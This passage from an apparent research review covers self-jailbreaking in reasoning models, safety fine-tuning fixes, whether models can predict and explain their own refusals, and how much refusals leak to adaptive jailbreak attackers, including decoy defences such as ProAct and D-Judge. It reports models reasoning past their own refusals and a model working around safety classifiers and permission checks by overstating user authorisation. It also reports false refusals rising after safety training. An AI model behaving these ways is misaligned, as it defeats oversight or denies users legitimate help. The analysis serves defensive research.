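To reduce harmful answers, Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems used to train s1.1-7B. The examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 in which a model works through a request using AI companies' usage policies. After retraining, the rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on science and mathematics. The same approach cut the rate from 81.7% to 8.1% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

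About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still had self-jailbreaking in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. Its internal activity also pointed less towards compliance, which fits the idea that self-jailbreaking matters most when a model is already inclined to help. The defence was weaker against requests written as jailbreaks. On one collection of these, the two retrained models still gave harmful answers 19.7% and 24.6% of the time. Retraining the Llama model on all of STAR-1 lowered its rate only from 24.6% to 21.4%, so more examples of the same kind would probably not close the gap.

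Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tried to repair the specific part of the reasoning that goes wrong. They divided each chain of thought into three stages, in which the model notices a risk, analyses it and chooses how to respond. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the model noticed the risk and then overrode its own judgement.

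Their definition of self-jailbreaking is broader than Yong and Bach's because it covers requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that Mao and colleagues use to test resistance to jailbreaks. Their 80% therefore doesn't measure how often models fail with no attacker present. The excuses differed too. In 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the model decided that it could answer if it added a warning. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent, and most of the rest involved faulty logic. A model that answers with a warning may still regard the request as harmful, so a drop in perceived harm may not explain the largest group of cases.

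Both repairs turn a model's flawed reasoning into better training examples. In Safety Recomposition, the model keeps the part where it noticed the risk and rewrites the analysis and the plan for responding. In Safety Backtrack, it keeps all of the original reasoning and adds a self-critique that corrects the mistake before the answer. Training then rewards the model for reproducing the correction and the safe answer, but not the flawed reasoning before them. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 8.0% with this method and 22.4% when it was trained on the whole text.

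The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on five safety tests (lower is better), followed by the average score on four reasoning and coding tests (higher is better). SafeKey is an existing method that trains models to produce a key sentence recognising the danger.

| Added training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% / 81.3 | 36.3% / 83.6 | 39.8% / 85.8 |
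| Safety Recomposition | 11.5% / 79.9 | 8.0% / 83.2 | 6.1% / 84.9 |
| Safety Backtrack | 11.5% / 80.8 | 8.7% / 83.3 | 9.9% / 83.6 |
| STAR-1 | 16.2% / 79.6 | 17.4% / 79.6 | 14.9% / 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.4% / 73.5 | 8.1% / 75.2 | 9.6% / 75.0 |

Both repairs made the models much safer and lowered their reasoning scores by at most about two points. SafeKey achieved similar safety but lowered reasoning scores by roughly eight to eleven points. Three of the five safety tests involve jailbreaks, so the other two are better measures of self-jailbreaking in the narrow sense. Safety Recomposition cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 45.5% to 13.2% on one of those two tests and from 13.6% to 1.9% on the other.

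None of these tests measures false refusals, and Ri and colleagues found a serious increase in them. When they trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, its harmful answers on a difficult set of requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its false refusals rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. False refusals also rose in two of the other three models. GPT-OSS-20B made fewer false refusals but gave many more harmful answers. Yong and Bach used a twentieth of the data and mixed it into the original training, which may cause fewer false refusals, but their main tests covered only harmful requests and reasoning ability.

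A method can also look much better on one set of tests than on another. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on safety reasoning it wrote itself, reports that a combined rate of harmful answers and false refusals fell from 19.57% to 4.50% on Qwen3-8B. On Ri and colleagues' harder requests, the same method reduced that model's harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its false refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. A small amount of safety reasoning can clearly restore refusals, but the evidence that it teaches models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is much weaker.

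### Evidence from frontier models

No one appears to have directly replicated Yong and Bach's experiment on leading commercial models, probably in part because outside researchers can rarely read those models' full chains of thought. The closest test comes from Li and colleagues, who ran four of the models they tested with reasoning switched on and off. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to deliver what the user asked for on 85.5% of 200 prompts without reasoning and 85.0% with it. For GPT-5.3, the figures were 87.5% and 88.5%. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, which fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, a difference of three prompts.

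If reasoning regularly led these models to abandon refusals, we would expect a larger drop. But changes in both directions could cancel out, leaving the totals similar. The comparison also can't measure the effects of reasoning training, because the same trained model answers in both modes.

There is a loose parallel in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored during internal use. The model was trying to finish a user's task, and the system card does not present these cases as reversed refusals of harmful requests. But like the smaller models, it sometimes credited the user with something the user had not said.

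## How well do models know when and why they refuse?

An explanation can expose a weakness in a refusal only if it is accurate, so the risk depends partly on how well models know their own behaviour. Predicting whether it will refuse a request and identifying what causes the refusal are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Similarly, someone can be sure that they would turn down a job offer and still be wrong about whether the salary or the commute put them off.

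### Predicting a refusal

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from safe educational questions to plainly harmful demands. Gondil added two paraphrases of each request and collected 3,754 data points. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then responded to the same request in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction.

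A model that expects to refuse everything will correctly predict every refusal, so Gondil needed a measure that also counts false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, provides one called sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 has a *d*′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. With rates of 0.70 and 0.40, *d*′ falls to about 0.78. *d*′ would be 0 if the predictions were unrelated to the behaviour.

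The four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. The table shows their sensitivity and the percentage of correct predictions, overall and for requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

| Model | *d*′ | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
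| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Llama had the lowest accuracy despite its high sensitivity because it predicted far more refusals than it made. It was nearly always right about the requests it refused, but it also predicted refusals for almost a third of the requests it nearly always answered. Sonnet 4 erred in the same direction. In 60 of its 63 mistakes, it predicted a refusal but answered. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split between the two directions.

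All four models did much worse on requests that they refused only some of the time. Gondil reports that *d*′ fell by 40% to 75% near this boundary. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because a group of requests that a model almost never refuses contains very few refusals for calculating a hit rate. Accuracy is easier to interpret. With three wordings per request, the middle groups consist mostly of requests that the model refused once or twice, so always guessing the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better than that, and the two Claude models were right 75% to 79% of the time.

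For some models, confidence ratings helped identify correct predictions. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. But GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its errors, so a user could not have relied on its ratings to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. The model may have predicted roughly how it would respond, but not whether a researcher would call the response a refusal.

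### Self-knowledge or a good guess?

A model could predict most of its refusals without any special knowledge of itself. It could do so by recognizing that a request is harmful and that chatbots decline such requests, and another model could predict the same refusals this way. Gondil did not compare the models with an outside predictor, so their high scores don't show that they used introspection.

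*Would this change your answer?* compares how well models predict their own behaviour and each other's, though it covers behaviour in general rather than refusals specifically. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and trained each on the same data about the other. The models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. If this holds for refusals, an attacker would learn little from a model's account of why it refused that another capable model could not work out from the same evidence.

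Models may not try to predict their own behaviour unless they are trained to. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models without this training refused about half of the hypothetical questions about their behaviour, sometimes replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said.

### Testing a stated reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the response. To test this, researchers change only the factor that the explanation names and ask again. If the phrase "blow up" caused the balloon refusal, the model should answer when asked how to inflate a balloon, but still refuse when asked how to blow up a beach ball. Without the beach ball question as a control, we couldn't tell whether the model had responded to the named factor or would have responded the same way to any change in wording.

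Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought in reasoning models can influence whether they refuse. A rationale in the final answer usually comes after the refusal, so it can't have caused the refusal, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

Jordan directly tested whether asking for usable material, such as instructions or code, causes refusals. Jordan, rather than the models, proposed this cause. The test used 265 requests for such material that production models refused some of the time, none of them from the plainly harmful part of the collection. Jordan rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every try, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. This suggests that the kind of output requested mattered a great deal, although Jordan did not run a control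 that changed the wording but still asked for usable material. The result is mostly reassuring, because removing this cause of refusal meant giving up the usable material.

In the same study, Claude Opus 5's past behaviour predicted its refusals better than its own account of what it would refuse. When Jordan asked it to write questions that it would refuse, only 22.5% passed a screening test that required at least one refusal in four tries. When a model saw real examples of refused and answered questions, 70.0% of the questions it wrote passed.

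A model's stated judgement of a request can also differ from whatever makes it refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) studied political requests and found that three models refused 20.6% of those they themselves had labelled as not mobilising people to act together. An explanation that the models refused these requests to avoid stirring up collective action would be hard to reconcile with the labels, though they might have refused for other reasons.

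The same rationale may also be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the internal signals linked to refusal in four models. In OLMo and GPT-OSS, refusal tracked perceived harm, although only the OLMo evidence was causal. In the third model, refusal tracked moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Most of the rationales that Li and colleagues classified appealed to ethics, but their study did not test whether these were the models' real reasons for refusing.

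### Do models follow the rules they state?

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of stated refusal rules in *Self-CTRL*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe in two or three sentences what it will and won't write for a category of request, and under which conditions. Google's Gemini then read this rule and wrote new requests, some that Llama should refuse under the rule and some that it should answer. Llama refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused under its own rule.

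Pres and colleagues also had Gemini write 400 requests near the line between harmful and harmless, and predict Llama's response to each with and without the rule. They measured how much the rule helped with

*g* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

where *a*₀ is Gemini's accuracy without the rule and *a*₁ its accuracy with it. A perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one 0. Llama's rules scored −0.09. If Gemini had been right 60% of the time on its own, for instance, reading the rule would have lowered its accuracy to about 56%.

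The researchers then trained the model to make its rules and behaviour agree. They sampled a rule and a response separately, asked a panel of model judges whether the response followed the rule, and rewarded agreement. When they adjusted only the rules, *g* rose to 0.81, and Llama refused 92% of the requests its new rules implied it would refuse and answered 99% of those they implied it would answer. When they adjusted only the behaviour, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The rules still did not help Gemini predict the behaviour in this case.

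Developers can train a model's behaviour to fit its rules, which can remove weaknesses, or train its rules to fit its behaviour, which describes those weaknesses more accurately. After the second kind of training, another model could reliably write requests on either side of the line between answering and refusing. Pres and colleagues did not test adversarial requests, so their results don't show how much this would help someone with a harmful aim.

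A rule can also be accurate but too vague to be useful. In early attempts, the model often ended up saying that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. This might have been true by the model's own standard of safety, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. Pres and colleagues discouraged vague rules by giving the judges different ethical outlooks, so that they would be more likely to disagree about whether a response followed one.

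The researchers asked for these general rules in advance. A model might give a better reason for a specific refusal when responding to the actual request. The study therefore shows that stated policies can be unfaithful, but not how often the reason given in an ordinary refusal is wrong.

### Training a model to explain individual answers

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied explanations of single answers. They asked a model whether its answer would change if a particular part of the prompt were removed, and if so, to what. They then removed that part and compared the result with the prediction. Given a few examples but no additional training, Qwen3-8B made a fully correct prediction only 14% to 18% of the time.

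Training a model to explain itself creates a problem, because the training can also change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Guo and colleagues recorded how the original model behaved, built correct explanations from those records, and trained on them with the objective

*L* = *L*ₑ + *λD*

where *L*ₑ measures errors in the explanations, *D* measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original model's, and *λ* sets the penalty for drifting. The behaviour still changed somewhat. When it did, the new model's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than the old behaviour described in its training data. The researchers call this introspective coupling. It disappeared when they set *λ* to zero and let the behaviour drift freely.

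The researchers tested this on three tasks: multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and refusals. For the refusal task, they combined harmless and harmful requests with a short description of the user, such as someone who helps with a children's homework programme. The model had to predict whether it would still refuse or comply without that description. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation favoured its current behaviour 63% of the time on refusals, compared with 79% and 82% on the other tasks.

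The refusal result is weaker partly because the user's role seldom changed the outcome. If it changed the outcome for 2 requests in 100, a model that always predicted "no change" would be right 98% of the time without knowing anything about itself. The answer changed to a refusal so rarely that the trained model never learned to predict it, so the experiment doesn't show whether models could learn to recognise those cases. More varied examples would help, but developers want consistent refusals, so the best-behaved models will provide the fewest examples for this kind of training.

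Guo and colleagues found some evidence that the explanations draw on the same internal processes as the answers. On the multiple-choice task, they copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both its answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, up from 0.20 before training. A second copy of the model, trained on the first one's behaviour, also explained the first less well than the first explained itself.

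They interpret this as privileged access, meaning that a model can know something about itself that an outside observer cannot. That conflicts with the finding that models trained on the same evidence predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. The two tests differ in what the models had to explain and in how the training was controlled, and neither settles the question for refusals. The coupling result suggests that developers could keep explanations up to date as they change a model. When Guo and colleagues trained the model on short, direct refusals at the same time, its explanations changed to match the new behaviour without any new examples of correct explanations.

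### Why the boundary matters most to an attacker

Knowing the cause of a refusal is most useful when a request is close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change might get an answer and still ask for what the person wants. Someone whose request is far over the boundary doesn't need a model to tell them it needs a large change. But models' self-knowledge is weakest near the boundary. Gondil's models predicted their refusals badly there, and Llama's stated rules did not help Gemini with those requests.

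Some of this weakness comes from unstable behaviour. If small changes in wording make a model switch between refusing and answering, no explanation can predict every case. But instability can't account for all of it. Mayne and colleagues, whose models struggled to find the smallest edit that would change a prediction about someone's income, checked whether inconsistent predictions were the cause. They tried 50 versions of the prompt on a Llama model, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed in every version. The model couldn't locate the boundary between predictions even though that boundary was fairly stable.

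This gives some protection today, but developers shouldn't rely on it. Pres and colleagues found that training can make explanations much more accurate. Models may also improve without such training, though the evidence from successive models is mixed so far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its refusals more accurately than Sonnet 4, but its *d*′ was slightly lower, so it may have become less biased towards expecting a refusal without getting better at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer.

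An explanation can also help an attacker without being true, as long as it suggests a change that works. If a model blames the wrong word in a sentence, an attacker who rewrites the whole sentence might still remove the real trigger. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a harmless task. Small open-weight models chose between candidates described in short profiles, then named a fact as missing from a rejected candidate's profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

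Rastogi then added the supposedly missing fact in cases where it really was absent. In one group of three models choosing among four candidates, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57). The result did not clearly hold with six candidates or with three other models. The strongest effect in the study came from adding an irrelevant sentence, which changed the choice more often when it went into the profile the model had criticised than into one the model had not mentioned. So a stated reason can point to a sensitive part of a prompt even when the reason's content doesn't matter. But the criticised candidate may have been the runner-up, and therefore easier to promote, and Rastogi could check this in only one model and with very few cases.

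The objection is plausible, but a request that succeeds after being reworded to fit a wrong explanation doesn't prove that the explanation helped. GPT-5.2 treated about 75 of Gondil's 300 requests inconsistently across paraphrases, so some attempts would succeed even with arbitrary rewording. A fair test would compare people who read the model's real explanation, an unrelated one, or none. It would count only successful requests that still served their original purpose.

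## How much does a refusal tell someone who keeps trying?

Even from a bare refusal, an adaptive attacker learns that this version of the request didn't work. They may learn more from a rationale. Information theory lets us measure the amount of information in bits. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when we thought both answers equally likely.

### Counting what a refusal reveals

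Suppose a reply can fall into several classes, and the asker expects them with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The average information from seeing which class it falls into is the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If a model refuses without explaining why, the asker learns at most 1 bit per request from whether it refuses, because there are only two outcomes. The asker learns less when the outcome is easier to guess. Someone who is 95% sure that the model will refuse learns only about 0.29 bits on average from trying.

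If a refusal also names one of five equally likely categories, the category adds log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But people who ask for something harmful usually have a good idea of what is wrong with it. Someone who is 95% sure of the category, with the remaining 5% spread evenly over the other four, learns about 0.39 bits on average when the refusal names it.

That average combines a gain of 0.07 bits when the refusal names the expected category with a gain of 6.3 bits when it names one of the other four. The person with the balloon question is in the second case, because nothing in the question seemed to concern explosives. Someone who was wrongly refused can therefore learn much more from a named category than someone who knew their request was harmful. But an attacker who has disguised a request may not know whether the model recognised its real subject or objected to something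 else, and can find out from the category.

A rationale that is sometimes wrong also carries less information. If the five categories are equally likely but the stated category is right only 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly among the other four, it provides about 1.20 bits instead of 2.32. The poor self-knowledge that Gondil and others found would reduce the information in a rationale in the same way.

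For a specific reason in free text, counting possible messages is no help. There are so many ways to write a twenty-word sentence that its entropy could be large even if the sentence only repeated that the model had refused. What matters is how much the reply reduces uncertainty about something the attacker wants to know. If *T* is that unknown and *Z* is the reply, this is the mutual information:

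*I*(*Z*;*T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*)

The last term is the uncertainty about *T* that remains after reading the reply.

### From bits to attempts

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to work out how many attempts an attacker needs. If the attacker has to pick out one of *K* equally likely possibilities and accepts a chance *ε* of being wrong, the number of queries *N* must satisfy

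*N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

where *I* is the average information per reply. With 1,024 possibilities and a 5% chance of error, the attacker needs at least 8.5 bits. The table applies this to an invented case in which the model refuses half of the attempts and every bit in the reply helps the attacker.

| What the attacker sees | Average bits per reply | Fewest replies needed |
|---|---|---|
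| Refusal or answer only | 1.00 | 9 |
| Also one of five categories, all equally likely | 2.16 | 4 |
| The same, but the named category is right 80% of the time | 1.60 | 6 |
| Also one of five categories, and the attacker was 95% sure which | 1.19 | 8 |

Learning the category saves five attempts for an attacker who knows nothing, but only one for an attacker who is already well informed. Real attackers would need more attempts than this, because they can't choose perfect questions and much of what they learn doesn't help them get around the refusal.

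Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler limit, *N* ≥ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*, which cannot hold in general. If *T* is a yes-or-no fact and one reply reveals it completely, that reply carries 1 bit and a single query is enough, but the formula requires at least seven for a 1% chance of error.

Researchers ran attacks on seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated how much information each kind of reply gave about whether an attack had worked. Doubling the information roughly halved the number of queries needed, but only when the attacks adapted to earlier replies. Attackers needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred if they also saw the probabilities behind its choice of words, and a few dozen if they saw its full chain of thought.

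So there is a good case for hiding the full chain of thought from users. The results are much less informative about the reasons a model ordinarily gives for refusing. The lowest level of disclosure was the full text of the answer, including any reason the model gave, so the experiments grouped refusals that gave a reason with those that didn't.

A refusal without an explanation still gives an attacker information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes an attack that defeated some of the strongest commercial safeguards using one bit per query, which showed whether a classifier had flagged it. A company that stops explaining its refusals may slow such a search, but the attacker still gets that bit.

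### The comparison with login errors

Many websites make their login refusals deliberately vague. They show "incorrect username or password" so that an attacker can't tell which was wrong. If the site revealed that a username didn't exist, an attacker could first find out which accounts exist and then try passwords only on those. For a single account with 1,000 possible usernames and 1,000 possible passwords, finding the username first and then the password takes at most 2,000 attempts, whereas guessing both at once can take a million.

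The vague message helps because it stops the attacker from solving one part of the problem at a time. A similar issue arises in AI systems with several layers of safeguards, and *STACK* (2025) recommends making refusals look alike whether a classifier or the model itself declined. This would hide which layer blocked the request, but the company could still name the subject that caused the refusal, since any layer could return "I can't help with that because it concerns explosives."

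The password comparison works less well for the reason behind a refusal. A password is an arbitrary secret that gives full access to an account. Someone whose request concerns explosives usually knows that already, and companies publish rules about what their models won't do. As with the email provider's fraud filter, a reason works like a password hint only when it reveals a superficial trigger or a fact about the user that the model cannot check.

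Vague login errors also make things harder for honest users, who can't tell whether they misspelled their email address or forgot their password. Websites make up for this with password resets, and they limit the number of login attempts. Someone whose request is wrongly refused by a model often has nothing like a reset link, so the explanation may be the only help available.

### Replacing refusals with decoys

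Some researchers try to stop attackers from reliably telling even whether a model has refused. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that accurate refusals guide automated attackers, which use a scoring model to judge each reply and keep revising the request until a reply is scored as a success. They propose a defence, ProAct, that gives these attackers a harmless decoy that looks like a success, so that they stop.

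ProAct has three parts. An analyser reads the whole conversation, decides whether the user's purpose is malicious and, if so, names the topic in a few words. A second model writes the decoy. It is given the topic but not the original request, which lowers the risk of answering the request by mistake. A third model checks whether the decoy looks harmful enough to fool a scorer, and sends it back with criticisms if it doesn't. Requests that the analyser classifies as harmless go to the ordinary model.

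We can write the aim as finding a reply *r* for which

*a*(*r*) × (1 − *h*(*r*)) = 1

where *a*(*r*) is 1 if the attacker's scorer counts the reply as a success and *h*(*r*) is 1 if the reply is actually harmful. The product is 1 only when the scorer is wrong in the way that the defender wants.

In the paper's February 2026 revision, ProAct lowered the average attack success rate by 61 percentage points on Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, and by 11 points on GPT-5-mini. Much of this difference comes from the starting rates, which were about 86% on Qwen-7B and 19% on GPT-5-mini. ProAct eliminated about 71% of successful attacks on Qwen-7B and 60% on GPT-5-mini. The headline figure of "up to 92%" is the best single result, not an average.

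#### How Zhao and colleagues counted successes

The success rates come from the attack programs' own reports, which is a strange choice when the defence is designed to make those reports wrong. If Zhao and colleagues had counted every reported success, each decoy that fooled an attack program would have made the defence look worse. Since the rates fell, they presumably left the decoys out, but they describe neither how they did this nor any independent check of which replies were really harmful, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

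The decoys convinced other models. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 rated 100 of them for how fully they complied with the harmful request, giving average scores of 4.80 and 4.52 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues attribute roughly 70% of the successful defences on one test set to a scorer that mistook a decoy for a real success and ended the attack. The model's existing safeguards presumably account for most of the rest.

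#### Do refusals really guide the attacker?

In an appendix to the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues try to show the effect of refusals directly by following 100 automated attacks against a filter that refuses malicious requests. Of these attacks, 12% had succeeded after one attempt, 26% after two, 36% after three, 80% after four and 100% after five. They conclude that the attacker learned from the filter's accurate refusals how to get past it.

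According to its caption, however, the table covers only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the final figure had to be 100%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the first would account for at least a fifth of all successes within five attempts. It accounted for only 12%, while the fourth accounted for 44%. Later attempts therefore seemed to work better, but the experiment had no group of attackers who kept trying without seeing the refusals, so it can't show that the refusals caused the improvement. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns of a related problem, that one attack may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

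Another result in the appendix is better evidence. On 3,817 harmful requests to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, a persistent multi-turn attack succeeded 88.7% of the time with no added defence. The rate was 86.6% when ProAct's analyser returned ordinary refusals and 29.7% when it triggered decoys. Both defences detected malicious requests in the same way, so the 57-point difference between them must come mainly from what the attacker received.

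Decoys had a smaller advantage over refusals, 14 points, in a test reported in the paper's first version. Two strong attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 89% of the time on average with no added defence, 61% with the analyser and refusals, and 47% with the full system. The uncertainty about how Zhao and colleagues counted successes affects these comparisons too.

Honest users whom the analyser misjudges would also receive decoys, meaningless material that looks like an answer, without learning that anything had gone wrong. This hidden safeguard raises ethical questions that a bare refusal does not. Zhao and colleagues found almost no loss on a general test of following instructions, but the test did not focus on harmless requests that look dangerous, where such mistakes are most likely.

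### Misleading the scorer without changing the meaning

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mislead automated attackers without changing the content of replies. A small model rewrites every reply before the company sends it. The new wording is meant to keep the same meaning for a reader but get a higher harm score from an automated judge. The attacker then revises its requests using a score that no longer tracks its progress.

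To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues produced several versions of the same replies and used a safety classifier to score how harmful each looked. They trained the rewriter first to turn lower-scoring versions into higher-scoring ones, and then to prefer the higher-scoring of two versions. A separate check tests whether the original reply implies the rewritten one and vice versa. If either test fails, the system tries again, up to five times.

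Gong and colleagues' defence cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks from 58.3% to 8.6% on 159 harmful requests to GPT-4o. They judged success from the model's original reply, before any rewriting, so rewritten replies could not distort the result by fooling the scorer. They also tested ProAct on the same attacks and found an average success rate of 42.4%, which is better than no defence but much weaker than ProAct's own results on most models. The best conventional safety classifier did slightly better than ProAct, at 40.4%.

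The attack that best withstood the defence still succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% without the defence. Gong and colleagues used this attack to find out why the defence works. To test whether attackers were stopping too early because they thought they had succeeded, the researchers made the attack continue after a perfect score. Its success rate rose to 30.8%, so early stopping accounted for about a quarter of the defence's benefit. They also trained a version of the defence that made replies look less harmful instead of more, which cut the success rate from 73.0% to 34.8%. Both results suggest that the attack depended on accurate scores to choose its next request as well as to decide when to stop.

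Telling the scorer that replies might have been rewritten made little difference, but the choice of scorer mattered more. In a test with a different scoring scale, the defence cut the same attack's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the scorer, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4. The defence may become less effective as models get better at scoring.

The rewriting made the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users. Scores on a test of following instructions barely changed, but the average on a test of multi-turn conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. An AI judge marks the second test, so wording designed to influence AI judges could have caused part of that fall. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unlikely to stop someone who has already perfected a request on another model, because that person doesn't need feedback from the defended one.

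D-Judge preserves meaning when it rewrites a reply, so if the original refusal includes a reason, the rewritten one should too. A company could in principle tell a person why it refused and still make the reply a poor guide for an automated scorer. This is only a possibility, because Gong and colleagues did not test refusals with different amounts of explanation. An attacker who reads the reason instead of relying on the score would still learn why the model refused.

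### How much does the rationale add?

ProAct and D-Judge give good reason to think that feedback matters to automated attackers. But they compare truthful replies with misleading ones, so they don't show that explaining a refusal is dangerous. A misleading reply can leave an attacker worse off than no reply. The benefit of misleading an attacker therefore doesn't measure the information in a truthful refusal, let alone the extra information in a rationale.

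The closest evidence comes from *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which attributes most of its automated attack's improvement to remembering failed attempts and why they failed. The attacker's own evaluator supplied those reasons, so an attacker that can explain its own failures may gain little from the model's explanations. The model's explanations could be more accurate, though, because only the model has access to its own internal activity. It is still unclear whether models can use that access to explain their refusals.

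A direct test of whether explanations help attackers would vary the explanation given with each refusal and keep the adaptive attacker, the target model and the number of attempts the same. A search found no such study. This is the largest gap in the evidence on this question, and it would not be hard to fill.

To test this, researchers could show different groups of attackers a bare refusal, a refusal that names a category, one that gives the model's specific reason, or one that gives an unrelated reason. The unrelated reason controls for the possibility that any longer reply prompts attackers to try something new. The researchers would also need to include harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, to measure how many more of those requests honest users could resolve when given an explanation.

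A refusal's rationale stays in the conversation, where it can affect the model's next reply as well as the attacker's next request. After naming the danger, the model might detect it more readily in a reworded request, or it might treat the request as safe once the named detail has changed. A simple comparison would not separate the effects on the model and the attacker, but researchers could do so by independently controlling what the attacker sees and what stays in the model's conversation history. For example, the history could contain the full reason while the attacker sees only the bare refusal.

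The test would also have to be fairly large. If 10% of attacks succeed after bare refusals and 15% after explained ones, researchers using different requests in each group would need about 680 per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 159 per group, the number of requests Gong and colleagues used, researchers could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 21% or more. Giving the same requests to every group would reduce the number needed. A small study that found no difference would be weak evidence that explanations are safe.

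### The defender also learns from repeated attempts

An attacker who keeps trying also gives the company information. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that changes during an attack. A small model rewrites each request before the main model receives it, to make harmful intentions clearer and harmless requests easier to answer. When the main model refuses, the system treats the request as harmful and updates the small model to make similar refusals more likely.

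An attack often consists of many slight variations on one request, so the system could learn too much from a narrow set of examples. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each update *g* into a part that points in the same direction as recent updates, *g*∥, and a part that is new, *g*⊥. The system then applies

*g*′ = *λg*∥ + *g*⊥

with *λ* set to 0.01, so that it almost ignores repetition and still learns from what is new. It also keeps practising on a mixture of older harmful and harmless requests.

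Against one automated attack, a safety classifier's measure of harmful output was 0.67 with no defence, 0.40 with the rewriting model alone and 0.23 when that model also learned during use. Learning lowered this measure by a further 0.17, a substantial gain that came from information the attacker could not avoid giving.

The system's weak point is its assumption that a refused request is harmful. It detects refusals by searching for any of 208 stock phrases, so it would count a false refusal as evidence of harm, which could make the next one more likely. It might therefore treat a user whose balloon question keeps being refused much like an attacker. Kaneko and colleagues report better answers to harmless requests overall, but they measured how well the model predicted reference answers and did not count false refusals.

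Companies can also use repeated attempts to detect attacks, without retraining anything. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps evidence across sessions and groups related requests from different sessions. The search by Davies and colleagues set off many flags before it succeeded. They recommend this kind of monitoring across interactions because their attack is hard to stop within a single one.

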